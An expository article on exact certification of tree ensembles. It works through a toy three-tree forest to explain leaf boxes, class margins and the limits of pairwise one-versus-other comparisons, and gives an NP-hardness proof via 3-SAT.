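# Exact certification of tree ensembles: proving that no input in a region is assigned a target class

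## Tree ensembles, leaf boxes and the question a verifier answers

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that sums or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common forms are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Both are used mostly on tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers such as a patient's age, height and weight. Exact certification of such a model means proving that no input in a given set receives a given class. This is possible in principle because a tree ensemble has only finitely many different outputs.

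### How the trees produce a class

A decision tree routes an input from its root to one of its leaves. Every internal node holds a test on a feature, such as "Age < 40". An input that passes the test goes left, an input that fails it goes right, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the tree's output. Some trees combine several features in one test, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because building them takes a lot of computation. Verifiers generally assume one feature per test.

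In a random forest, each leaf holds a vector with one number per class, typically the share of each class among the training examples that ended there. Training grows each tree on a different random subset of the data, so the trees disagree somewhat. In the software library scikit-learn, the forest averages the trees' vectors and predicts the class with the highest average. In *Random Forests*, Breiman instead had each tree vote for a single class, a difference that scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods* mentions. A verifier can handle both in much the same way, since a vote is a vector with a 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, but they are different functions and a proof about one does not carry over to the other.

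Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their leaf values to a constant base score. With two classes, the sign of a single sum determines the prediction. With more than two, boosting builds one ensemble per class. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes adding one regression tree per class at each iteration, so 100 iterations on a ten-class problem produce 1,000 trees. Each class has its own sum, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities.

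Neither applying softmax nor dividing a forest's sums by the number of trees changes which class ranks first. A verifier that checks only the predicted class can therefore ignore both steps and use the plain sums as the class scores. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, accordingly treat both forests and boosted trees as a sum of trees followed by a post-processing step.

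### A forest small enough to check by hand

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, use a toy forest with three trees, three features (age, height and body mass index, or BMI) and three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Its eight leaves are these:

| Tree | Tests on the path to the leaf | Counts for classes [0, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age < 40 | [5, 2, 4] |
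| 1 | Age ≥ 40 | [5, 18, 12] |
| 2 | Height < 200 | [2, 3, 13] |
| 2 | Height ≥ 200, Age < 50 | [3, 17, 3] |
| 2 | Height ≥ 200, Age ≥ 50 | [5, 0, 0] |
| 3 | BMI < 28 | [8, 1, 1] |
| 3 | BMI ≥ 28, Height < 200 | [1, 2, 13] |
| 3 | BMI ≥ 28, Height ≥ 200 | [1, 17, 2] |

For someone aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20, tree 1 returns [5, 2, 4], tree 2 returns [2, 3, 13] and tree 3 returns [8, 1, 1]. The total is [15, 6, 18], so the forest predicts class 2.

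These numbers are raw counts of training examples, which Devos and colleagues chose for readability, and the forest adds them directly. A forest that first divided each leaf's counts by their total, as real ones usually do, would give this same person roughly [1.37, 0.45, 1.19] and predict class 0. The toy forest must therefore be read literally, as a sum of counts. A proof about a real model likewise concerns the exact function that the software computes.

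### Leaf boxes and leaf combinations

The tests on the path to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, and together the intervals form the leaf's box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the boxes from the root downwards. In the root's box, every feature runs from −∞ to ∞. Each test then narrows only the interval of the feature it tests. If a node's box confines feature t to the interval from l to u, and the node tests whether t is below τ, the left child's interval for t ends at min(u, τ) and the right child's starts at max(l, τ). (Software differs on which side an input exactly at the threshold goes.) The box for the middle leaf of tree 2 has Height from 200 upwards, Age below 50 and any BMI. One pass over a tree with n nodes and d features yields all its boxes in time proportional to n times d. Since every input ends in exactly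 one leaf, the boxes of a single tree cover the input space without overlapping.

If we choose one leaf from each tree, an input can reach all of them only if their boxes share a point. This is easy to check one feature at a time, by testing whether any value lies between the largest of the lower ends and the smallest of the upper ends. If such a value exists for every feature, the intersection of the boxes is also a box, and the chosen leaves form a leaf combination. Chen and colleagues call this a valid tuple. Devos, Meert and Davis (2021) call it an output configuration in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani speak of equivalence classes of inputs.

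Every input in the shared box follows the same path through every tree, so all of them get the same leaf values and exactly the same scores. A verifier therefore needs to check each such box only once, even though the box may contain uncountably many inputs.

In the toy forest there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to choose one leaf per tree. Three of them are impossible because they require an age both below 40 and at least 50, and another five because they require a height both below 200 and at least 200. The remaining ten cover every person the model could be given.

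The number of path combinations is finite but can be very large. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani put it at 2^(d·B) for B trees of depth d, which is 2^100 for twenty trees of depth five. Many of these combinations are impossible because their tests contradict each other, but answering the verifier's question is still NP-hard in general, and much of the work on verification consists of ways to avoid checking the combinations one by one.

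### The question, and what counts as an answer

A region is a box that the user chooses, with one interval per feature. Write F_k(x) for the score of class k on input x. Given a region R and a target class c, the formal question is:

Is there an x in R such that F_c(x) > F_k(x) for every other class k?

By the argument above, this is the same as asking whether some leaf combination has a box that intersects R and leaf values that give class c the highest score. The class margin is class c's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the question is equivalent to whether the margin is positive anywhere in R.

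If the answer is yes, the verifier should return a counterexample, an input in R that the model assigns to the target class. Any point in the overlap between R and the box of the combination the verifier found works, and anyone can confirm it by running the model once. If the answer is no, the result is a certificate that the model never predicts the target class in R. A certificate is harder to check than a counterexample because it is valid only if the verifier handled every combination correctly.

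A verifier is sound if it never issues a certificate when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns either a certificate or a counterexample, and exact if it is both sound and complete.

A quick method from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani is sound but not complete. It finds the smallest and largest leaf values for each class in each tree, then adds the minimums and the maximums separately over the trees. In the toy forest, class 0 must score between 8 and 18, class 1 between 3 and 52, and class 2 between 5 and 38. If the maximum for class 0 were below the minimum for either rival, that would be a valid certificate, obtained by reading only eight leaves. Here it is above both minimums, so the method is inconclusive. The ranges ignore which leaves can occur together, so their overlap is not evidence that class 0 ever wins.

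Ordinary testing has the opposite weakness. It can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, because the inputs between the tested points remain unexamined. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, gives an example. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground during an earthquake, and the model was a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with four features and 82.5% test accuracy. Kumar wanted it never to predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face (an open edge, towards which the ground moves) when the shaking was weaker than 0.35 g. He ran the model on a uniform grid with 200 values per feature, or 1.6 billion points, of which about 33 million lay in that region. After 184 seconds this search had found no violation, whereas a logic solver working on the trees themselves found one in 0.19 seconds.

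The violations sat in a sliver between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the free face, on almost flat ground. The grid missed them because its step in distance was about 0.0165 km, more than three times the width of the sliver. A finer grid would have caught this one, but nobody knows in advance how fine the grid must be, and the number of points grows with the fourth power of the resolution even with only four features. The solver can also prove that no violation of this requirement exists. It did so for a differently built model with an accuracy of 67.2%, which Kumar had constrained to respond to each feature in the physically expected direction.

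### From yes or no to a distance

Much of the research is about robustness, which is how far a correctly classified input must move before the model gets it wrong. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single feature, known as the L∞ or max norm. The inputs within distance r of x are then those in which each feature i lies between x_i − r and x_i + r. This "ball" of radius r is a box, so it is a region of the kind already defined. A ball measured by ordinary straight-line distance would be round and would not qualify. Using one radius for all features makes little sense if they come in different units, and Chen and colleagues first rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1.

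The robustness question is usually untargeted and asks whether any class other than the correct one can occur in the region. The targeted question asks about one chosen class. In both cases, the answer can change only from no to yes as the radius r grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. A verifier can therefore be used in a binary search over r, which shrinks the radius after a counterexample and enlarges it after a certificate. Chen and colleagues use ten such steps in their experiments.

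In the toy forest, the search starts from the person above (Age 32, Height 175, BMI 20), assuming that class 2 is correct and that the critical radius is between 0 and 40. At r = 20 the region allows ages from 12 to 52, heights from 155 to 195 and BMIs from 0 to 40. Only four leaf combinations intersect this region, with totals [15, 6, 18], [8, 7, 30], [15, 22, 26] and [8, 23, 38]. Class 2 wins all four, so this hand check certifies the region. At r = 30 there is a counterexample, because raising the height to 201 gives [16, 20, 8], which is class 1. The next radius, 25, also has a counterexample, at a height of exactly 200. The search then finds certificates at 22.5 and 23.75 and closes in on 25. Ten halvings narrow the starting interval from a width of 40 to about 0.04.

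With an exact verifier, the search can bracket the true distance to the nearest misclassified input arbitrarily tightly. With a verifier that is sound but incomplete, the search must treat "unknown" as a possible counterexample and shrink the radius. The result is a lower bound on the true distance, so the prediction is guaranteed to hold within that radius and may hold beyond it. Kantchelian and colleagues skip the search and formulate finding the smallest misclassifying change as an optimisation problem.

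Regions can also have shapes other than balls. Chen and colleagues also fix every feature except one and let that one vary freely, to see whether it can change the prediction by itself. For the person above, with Height 175 and BMI 20, the totals are [15, 6, 18] below age 40 and [15, 22, 26] from age 40 on. Class 2 has the highest total in both cases, so changing age alone cannot change the prediction.

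A harder question is whether the toy forest ever predicts class 0 anywhere in the input space, which is the largest possible region. Each tree has a leaf in which class 0 has the highest count. Together those three leaves would give [18, 3, 5], and class 0 would win easily, but reaching all three requires someone who is both under 40 and at least 50. The four combinations from the r = 20 check cover everyone shorter than 200, and class 2 wins all four. The remaining six combinations all have heights of 200 or more. To win any of them, class 0 would have to beat both class 1 and class 2 in the same combination.

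## The class margin and the pairwise reduction

Three classes are harder than two because the target class must beat two rivals at once. With two classes there is only one rival, so the verifier only has to track the sum F(x), whose sign gives the prediction. To prove that no input in a region is assigned the positive class, it is enough to show that the maximum of F over the region is negative. Devos and colleagues put robustness checking in this form in 2021 for an input that the model classifies as negative. For an input classified as positive, the verifier looks for the minimum of F instead. A two-class forest produces two sums, and their difference takes the place of F.

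### The margin with more than two classes

Suppose the target class has number 0, which costs nothing because we can always renumber the classes. In symbols, the class margin at an input x is then

M(x) = F_0(x) − max over c ≠ 0 of F_c(x).

The class margin M compares the score of the target, class 0, with that of the highest-scoring rival at x, which may vary with x. The verifier maximises M over the region. A positive maximum comes with a counterexample, and a negative maximum is a certificate, because at each input in the region at least one rival scores higher than class 0.

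In their 2024 paper, Devos and colleagues write this objective with class probabilities, but their search adds up raw leaf values. Both versions have the same sign because neither averaging nor the softmax changes the order of the classes. For boosted trees, the raw difference F_0(x) − F_c(x) is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. If the raw margin never rises above −0.7 in a region, some rival is at least twice as probable as the target at every input there.

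This shortcut works only for questions about which class has the highest score. A requirement that the model never give class 0 a probability above 0.9 depends on all the class sums together. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) uses a method that computes the model's confidence. The method extends directly to multiclass forests, but multiclass boosted trees need extra handling for the softmax, such as a piecewise linear approximation.

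The same margin is also used outside robustness. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues study tree ensembles that choose actions for a planning system or a robot. Each action is a class, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The verifier must determine whether the policy ever takes a given action in a given set of states. Because this question concerns a single class, they maximise the margin of that action over all the others.

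For the toy forest, the ten leaf combinations give these scores and differences:

| Height | Age | BMI | Scores [0, 1, 2] | 0 minus 1 | 0 minus 2 | Margin of class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| < 200 | < 40 | < 28 | [15, 6, 18] | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| < 200 | < 40 | ≥ 28 | [8, 7, 30] | 1 | −22 | −22 |
| < 200 | ≥ 40 | < 28 | [15, 22, 26] | −7 | −11 | −11 |
| < 200 | ≥ 40 | ≥ 28 | [8, 23, 38] | −15 | −30 | −30 |
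| ≥ 200 | < 40 | < 28 | [16, 20, 8] | −4 | 8 | −4 |
| ≥ 200 | < 40 | ≥ 28 | [9, 36, 9] | −27 | 0 | −27 |
| ≥ 200 | 40 to 50 | < 28 | [16, 36, 16] | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| ≥ 200 | 40 to 50 | ≥ 28 | [9, 52, 17] | −43 | −8 | −43 |
| ≥ 200 | ≥ 50 | < 28 | [18, 19, 13] | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| ≥ 200 | ≥ 50 | ≥ 28 | [11, 35, 14] | −24 | −3 | −24 |

Every entry in the last column is negative, so the forest never predicts class 0. It comes closest for people aged 50 or more with a height of at least 200 and a BMI below 28, where class 1 wins by one count.

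### When the maximum is exactly zero

If the maximum margin is zero, class 0 ties for the highest score somewhere in the region but never has the highest score alone. Under the strict definition used so far, which requires the target to outscore every other class, class 0 is still never predicted. The deployed software may nevertheless return class 0 at these ties, because it has to return some class and a common rule is to choose the one with the lowest number.

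A verifier that does not know the tie rule should therefore treat a score of zero as a possible counterexample. The binary search in Devos and colleagues' 2021 paper does this by shrinking the distance whenever the upper bound on the score is zero or more. Jain and colleagues instead rely on the strict reading, in which a tie counts as a loss. They exclude unwanted inputs by adding trees that lower the target's score to or below the lowest possible rival score. The target can still tie on those inputs, so their proof relies on the strict reading.

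### Comparing the target with one rival at a time

Many verifiers for tree ensembles handle only two classes. The usual way to apply them to more is the pairwise reduction, which papers call one-versus-other. It replaces the question about the margin by a separate comparison with each rival, using the difference

D_c(x) = F_0(x) − F_c(x).

This difference is the output of another tree ensemble. For a forest, we keep the tests in every tree and replace the vector in each leaf with the target's entry minus the rival's. The leaf boxes and the ten combinations therefore stay the same. When we compare class 0 with class 1 in the toy forest, the leaves of tree 1 become 3 and −13, those of tree 2 become −1, −14 and 5, and those of tree 3 become 7, −1 and −16. The person aged 32 with Height 175 and BMI 20 now gets 3 − 1 + 7 = 9, which is the 15 for class 0 minus the 6 for class 1.

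Boosted trees need a different construction because each class has its own trees. With M trees per class, the difference ensemble combines the target's M trees with the rival's M trees, whose leaf values are negated, for a total of 2M. Chen and colleagues used this construction in 2019. For a model with ten classes and 100 trees per class, each comparison involves 200 trees, whereas the full margin involves all 1,000, and a single target requires nine comparisons.

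(The similar-sounding term "one-versus-rest" refers to something else, namely training one ensemble per class to separate that class from all the others combined.)

Any two-class verifier can now maximise D_c over the region. With C classes, each target requires C − 1 maximisations, and the hard part is determining what their results prove together.

### What the comparisons prove

Subtracting the highest rival score gives the smallest of the differences, so the margin is

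M(x) = min over c ≠ 0 of D_c(x).

The verifier wants the maximum of this over the region. The pairwise reduction takes the two steps in the opposite order, first maximising each difference and then looking at the smallest of the results. These are related by an inequality:

max over x of min over c of D_c(x) ≤ min over c of max over x of D_c(x).

For any input x in the region and any rival c, the margin at x is at most D_c(x), because the margin is the smallest of the differences, and D_c(x) is at most the maximum of D_c over the region. So no margin in the region exceeds any pairwise maximum, and the largest margin is at most the smallest pairwise maximum.

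If one of the pairwise maxima is negative, one rival outscores the target at every input in the region. The largest margin is therefore negative too, which is a valid certificate. A negative upper bound on that pairwise difference is enough, so the verifier doesn't need to compute the exact maximum, and it can skip the remaining rivals.

If all the pairwise maxima are positive, they don't show whether any input is assigned the target class, because the target may beat different rivals at different inputs. In the toy forest, class 0 beats class 1, by up to 9, only for people under 40 and shorter than 200. It beats class 2, by up to 8, only for people who are at least 200 tall, have a BMI below 28, and are either under 40 or at least 50. No person is in both sets. The smaller of the pairwise maxima is 8, but the largest margin is −1.

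Devos and colleagues use this forest to prove their Theorem 1, which covers any problem with more than two classes. Even if each rival has some input on which the target outscores it, there may be no input that the model assigns to the target.

The pairwise maxima also do not show that the target is unreachable. The paper's appendix lowers the count for class 1 by two in three of the eight leaves, turning [5, 18, 12] into [5, 16, 12], [3, 17, 3] into [3, 15, 3] and [1, 17, 2] into [1, 15, 2]. A person aged 51 with Height 204 and BMI 20 now gets [18, 17, 13], so the modified forest predicts class 0. But the pairwise maxima are still 9 and 8, and the same two leaf combinations still attain them. Class 0 is therefore reachable in only one of the two forests even though their pairwise maxima are identical, so no rule based only on these maxima can tell the forests apart.

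(The appendix also lists ages 40 to 50 among the inputs where class 0 beats class 2, for heights of 200 or more and a BMI below 28. Both classes score 16 there, so it is a tie. Class 1 scores 32 at those inputs in the modified forest, and the slip has no effect on the conclusion.)

Before giving up, we can run the full model on the concrete input that comes with each successful comparison, which takes almost no time. If the model assigns any of these inputs to the target class, that input is a counterexample. This check finds no counterexample in either toy forest. The input from the comparison with class 1 scores [15, 6, 18], so the model assigns it to class 2. The input from the comparison with class 2 scores [16, 20, 8] in the original forest and [16, 18, 8] in the modified one, so both forests assign it to class 1.

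The pairwise reduction is sound but not complete. It ends with a certificate, a counterexample or no answer, and with a sound two-class verifier it never produces a false certificate. It can produce a false alarm, but only if someone takes "the target can beat each rival" to mean "the model can predict the target".

When the pairwise comparisons fail on a whole region, they can still succeed after the region is split. In the toy forest, class 2 outscores class 0 in all four leaf combinations below a height of 200, and class 1 outscores class 0 in all six at 200 and above. Running the comparisons separately on each side of that height gives two certificates that together cover every input. Splitting always works if it goes far enough, though it could take many pieces, because all scores are constant inside the box of a single leaf combination and the two sides of the inequality are therefore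 equal.

The alternative is to consider all classes at the same input from the start. VoTE, a tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani published in 2019, passes the full vector of class scores for each feasible leaf combination to a property checker, which users can write themselves. This makes it simple to check whether the target has the highest score, but VoTE has to enumerate the combinations. In 2024 Devos and colleagues adapted the search in their verifier Veritas to maximise the margin directly. They wrote that they knew of no earlier approach able to reason about more than two classes simultaneously, which seems too strong given VoTE, but their method may well be the first to optimise the multiclass margin by a guided search.

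### Untargeted questions

None of this is a problem for ordinary robustness, which is an untargeted question. Call the correct class y. Leaving ties aside, the model fails to return y exactly when at least one rival outscores it. The untargeted question is therefore whether there are an input x and a rival c such that F_c(x) > F_y(x). We can choose the input first or the rival first, and it makes no difference:

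max over x of max over c of [F_c(x) − F_y(x)] = max over c of max over x of [F_c(x) − F_y(x)].

Here the pairwise reduction is exact, because the model misclassifies any input where a rival is ahead of y, whichever class it returns. If every comparison rules this out, y wins throughout the region. For example, in the four combinations that intersect the region of radius 20 around the person aged 32, class 2 leads class 0 by at least 3 and class 1 by at least 4. The smaller number, 3, is also the smallest lead of class 2 over its best rival anywhere in the region.

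Chen and colleagues do the same with distances, computing a robustness bound for each rival and reporting the smallest. For the person in the toy forest, class 0 first overtakes class 2 at a distance of 25, when the height reaches 200, and class 1 overtakes class 2 at the same distance. The smallest distance is 25, which agrees with the search in the previous section.

The individual distances are not targeted results. The original toy forest never predicts class 0, so the true distance to an input of class 0 is infinite, and 25 is only a lower bound. In the modified forest, the true distance is 25, because someone aged 50 with Height 200 and BMI 20 gets class 0.

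An experiment in the 2021 paper by Devos and colleagues is open to this misreading. They took images of handwritten digits from MNIST, picked a wrong digit y′ for each, and searched for a lower bound on the distance to the closest image "labeled y′". But they bounded the score of y′ minus the score of the correct digit. When this difference is positive, the model gets the image wrong, but it may return a third digit. Their distance bounds remain valid, since any image the model labels y′ must also score higher for y′ than for the correct digit. They also report that the bound was provably optimal in 99% of cases, but this refers to the distance at which y′ overtakes the correct digit, which may be smaller than the distance to the closest image the model labels y′.

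The criticism in the 2024 paper applies to targeted questions and does not affect untargeted robustness results obtained by pairwise comparison. The paper's introduction states more broadly that the usual way of checking robustness in multiclass ensembles returns incorrect results 7% to 30% of the time, but the theorem and the experiment behind that figure are both about targeted questions.

### Four variants of the objective

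Each of the two maxima in the margin problem can be replaced by a minimum, which gives four objectives. Devos and colleagues' implementation supports all four. The table lists what each one proves about class 0 in a region and its value for the original toy forest over the whole input space.

| Objective | If positive | If negative | Toy forest | Do pairwise comparisons always decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
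| Maximum of F_0 minus the highest rival | The model predicts class 0 somewhere | The model never predicts class 0 | −1 | No |
| Maximum of F_0 minus the lowest rival | Class 0 beats at least one rival somewhere | Class 0 ranks last everywhere | 9 | Yes |
| Minimum of F_0 minus the highest rival | The model predicts class 0 everywhere | Some input gets another class | −43 | Yes |
| Minimum of F_0 minus the lowest rival | Class 0 never ranks last | Class 0 ranks last somewhere | −15 | No |

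The minimum of F_0 minus the highest rival score over the region answers the untargeted robustness question, with class 0 as the correct class, and a single optimisation covers all rivals. Devos and colleagues rightly call this an elegant formulation of multiclass robustness checking, though C − 1 pairwise comparisons would give the same answer.

The last column of the table is not in their paper, but it follows from rewriting the objectives in terms of the differences D_c. The question of whether class 0 beats some rival somewhere becomes a maximum of maxima, and whether it wins everywhere becomes a minimum of minima. The order of two maxima or two minima doesn't affect the result. The other two objectives mix a maximum with a minimum, so the order matters. Pairwise comparisons can still prove that class 0 never ranks last if it beats one particular rival at every input. If there is no such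 rival, class 0 might still avoid last place by beating different rivals in different parts of the region.

### How often the comparisons are inconclusive

A contrived forest shows that the pairwise reduction can fail, but not how often. To find out, Devos and colleagues trained boosted ensembles and random forests on seven datasets, one of them synthetic, using four-fold cross-validation. From each test fold they drew 500 inputs that the model classified correctly. For each input, they took every wrong class as a target and checked whether the model assigns that class to any input within a fixed distance of the original. This adds up to 136,000 problem instances. More than a third of them come from the letter dataset, which has 26 classes and so 25 targets per input.

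They solved each instance once with the multiclass margin and once with pairwise comparisons, using Veritas for both. An instance counted as inconclusive if the target could beat every rival somewhere but the model assigned none of the inputs found in this way to the target. The multiclass result then showed whether the target was in truth reachable. These are the inconclusive instances as a percentage of all instances for each dataset:

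| Dataset | Classes | Boosted trees, target reachable | Boosted trees, target unreachable | Forests, target reachable | Forests, target unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| img (synthetic) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| wine | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| bean | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| mnist | 10 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| letter | 26 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| pendigits | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| sensorless | 11 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

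Outside the synthetic set, between 7% and 30% of the instances were inconclusive for boosted trees and between 9% and 27% for forests. On the synthetic set the figures were 1.8% and 5.3%. (Adding up the rounded entries in the table can miss these totals by a point.)

The paper's introduction calls all of these results incorrect, which is a bit harsh. A user who assumes that the target is reachable whenever it can beat each rival somewhere would be wrong only in the cases counted in the "unreachable" columns, which range from 0% to 16% for boosted trees and from 2% to 21% for forests.

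The "unreachable" columns are the ones that matter for certification, since each of these instances has a certificate that the pairwise method cannot find. The losses are larger as a share of the instances that have a certificate. On letter, the pairwise method misses about 36% of them for either kind of ensemble, and on sensorless it misses about 44% for forests. For boosted trees on the other six datasets, the loss is at most about 11%, and on mnist it is close to zero. The number of classes probably explains only part of the loss, because the method misses more certificates for forests on bean, which has seven classes, than for forests on pendigits, which has ten.

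The "reachable" columns are less reliable because they depend on which input the verifier returns for each comparison. Another verifier might return an input that the model does assign to the target, which would solve an instance now counted as inconclusive. According to a footnote in the paper, other methods would give exactly the same results. Any exact method would give the same answer on whether each comparison succeeds, but it may return different inputs. The "unreachable" columns do not have this problem, because no input in the region could have settled those instances.

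The models were also small, with 5 to 20 trees per class for boosting and 10 to 40 trees for the forests. Devos and colleagues chose these sizes so that no run would time out and make the comparison less clear. The shares for ensembles with hundreds of trees are unknown.

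## Why exact checking is hard, and the bounds that come from merging trees

All the maxima in the previous section are taken over leaf combinations, and they are hard to compute because there are so many combinations. A single tree avoids this difficulty because each leaf is a combination by itself. The tree assigns the target class to some input in a region exactly when a leaf that predicts the target has a box that intersects the region. One pass over the leaves is enough to check this, for any number of classes.

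### One tree takes linear time

The distance to the nearest misclassified input is just as easy to find for one tree. For each feature, we measure how far the input x must move to enter a leaf's interval, which is zero if x is already inside. The largest of these distances is the max-norm distance from x to the leaf's box. The smallest max-norm distance to any leaf with a wrong class is the exact answer. With n nodes and d features, this takes time proportional to nd.

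Chen and colleagues reduce this to n by computing the distances on the way down the tree. Each test narrows the interval of only one feature, so only that feature's gap can grow. The distance to the child's box is therefore the larger of that gap and the distance to the parent's box.

Suppose tree 2 of the toy forest were the whole model, and take the person with Age 32, Height 175 and BMI 20, whom it assigns to class 2. Going right at the root requires a height of 200, so the distance becomes 25. The leaf for ages below 50 requires no further change and predicts class 1. The leaf for ages from 50 up requires 18 extra years, which is less than 25, so its distance is also 25, and it predicts class 0. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the check stays linear in the number of leaves for other distance measures, including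 ordinary straight-line distance.

We could turn a forest into a single tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. The linear-time check would then apply. But the combined tree needs at least one leaf for every leaf combination, so the check would take time linear in the size of a tree that may be exponentially large.

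### A 3-SAT formula written as a tree ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues show that no algorithm is likely to avoid this growth by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a question about tree ensembles. A 3-SAT formula is a set of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. No known algorithm is fast on all such formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

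Take this formula with three clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or not c)

The translation turns each variable into a feature, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true". It builds one tree per clause, which tests the clause's three variables one after another. As soon as a variable makes the clause true, the path ends in a leaf with value 1. On the one remaining path, no variable makes the clause true, and the leaf's value is minus the number of clauses, here −3. In the tree for the second clause, this path is a > 0.5, b ≤ 0.5, c > 0.5.

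The ensemble adds up the three trees:

| a | b | c | Tree for clause 1 | Tree for clause 2 | Tree for clause 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| false | false | false | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| true | false | true | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| false | true | true | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The other four assignments make all the clauses true and also give 3. In general, with m clauses, an assignment that satisfies the formula gives a sum of m. If any clause is false, the sum is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. So the ensemble has an input with a positive sum exactly when the formula has a solution.

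If we add the five remaining clauses that contain all three variables, the formula has eight clauses, so each falsified leaf gets the value −8. Each of the eight assignments makes exactly one clause false, so the sum is always 7 − 8 = −1. Certifying that this ensemble never predicts the positive class proves that the formula has no solution.

Writing down the trees takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so a verifier that was fast on every tree ensemble would also let us solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. It would then let us quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers we can check quickly. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP, because we can check a counterexample by running the model, so the problem is NP-complete. The choice of distance doesn't matter, because finding any input with a positive sum is already hard.

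A certificate proves that the answer to the same question is "no". Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, list a version of this problem as coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for "no" answers. They fix some features of an input and ask whether the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take, which is certification over a box. Nobody knows a form of proof for coNP-complete problems that is always both short and quick to check, which is a deeper reason why a certificate is harder to check than a counterexample.

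The proof concerns the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by ordinary training might be easy to check in practice. A model of patients' heights and ages, for example, need not resemble a logic puzzle.

### How simple the trees can be

Checking is hard even when the trees are shallow. Each tree in the 3-SAT translation has only three tests and four leaves, and according to Wang and colleagues, checking is hard from depth two onwards. The 3-SAT trees have depth three, but we can prove the depth-two case by starting from another NP-complete problem, which asks whether some assignment makes at least k clauses true in a list of two-variable clauses. Each clause becomes a tree of depth two that returns 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and the ensemble's base score is −(k − 0.5).

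The problem is easy for trees of depth one if the region is a box. Such a tree, called a decision stump, tests only one feature, so we can group the stumps by feature and choose the best value for each feature separately. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) does this exactly in time proportional to T log T for T stumps, where the logarithm comes from sorting the thresholds.

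This works because in a box, changing one feature does not restrict the others. If the region instead limits straight-line distance, changing one feature leaves less room to change the others, and Wang and colleagues prove that checking even stumps is then NP-complete. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), which restricts larger trees during training so that exact checks take polynomial time, describes checking stumps as NP-complete for arbitrary norms. This is slightly too broad, since the max norm is an exception.

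### The leaf graph

For larger trees, we need to handle the combinations without listing all the impossible ones. Chen and colleagues first drop every leaf whose box lies entirely outside the region. They then represent the ensemble as a graph in which each remaining leaf is a node and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from different trees.

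The toy forest has eight leaves and 21 pairs of leaves from different trees. All but four of the pairs overlap:

| Leaf | Leaf it does not overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: Age < 40 | Tree 2: Height ≥ 200, Age ≥ 50 | Age |
| Tree 2: Height < 200 | Tree 3: BMI ≥ 28, Height ≥ 200 | Height |
| Tree 2: Height ≥ 200, Age < 50 | Tree 3: BMI ≥ 28, Height < 200 | Height |
| Tree 2: Height ≥ 200, Age ≥ 50 | Tree 3: BMI ≥ 28, Height < 200 | Height |

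A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair is joined. Of the 18 ways to choose one leaf per tree, ten avoid the four conflicts, and these are the ten leaf combinations we found earlier by hand.

The two counts agree because boxes that overlap pairwise always have a point common to all of them. This is not obvious, since an edge only means that two boxes share a point, and that point may be different for each pair. Three discs in a plane, for instance, can overlap pairwise without having a point common to all three.

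To see why, start with a single feature and several intervals, every two of which overlap. Take the interval with the largest lower end and the interval with the smallest upper end. (If ends tie, choose an interval that excludes its endpoint, if there is one.) These two intervals share some point p. Since p satisfies the tightest lower and upper limits, it lies in all the intervals.

Two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature. We can therefore repeat the argument for each feature and combine the resulting values into one input that lies in all the boxes.

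The region is also a box, so the same argument applies to it together with the leaves of a clique. Every leaf still in the graph overlaps the region, and the leaves of a clique overlap each other, so some input in the region reaches all of them. Conversely, if an input in the region reaches one leaf in each tree, those leaves overlap at that input. The leaf combinations that inputs in the region can reach are therefore exactly the cliques with one leaf per tree.

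If the region is not a box, this can fail. Suppose an input starts at (0, 0) and the changes to its two features may add up to at most 1. The boxes "first feature at least 0.6" and "second feature at least 0.6" each contain inputs in this region, and they overlap each other, but an input in both needs a total change of at least 1.2. Wang and colleagues handle such regions by intersecting the leaf boxes first and then measuring the distance from the input to the result.

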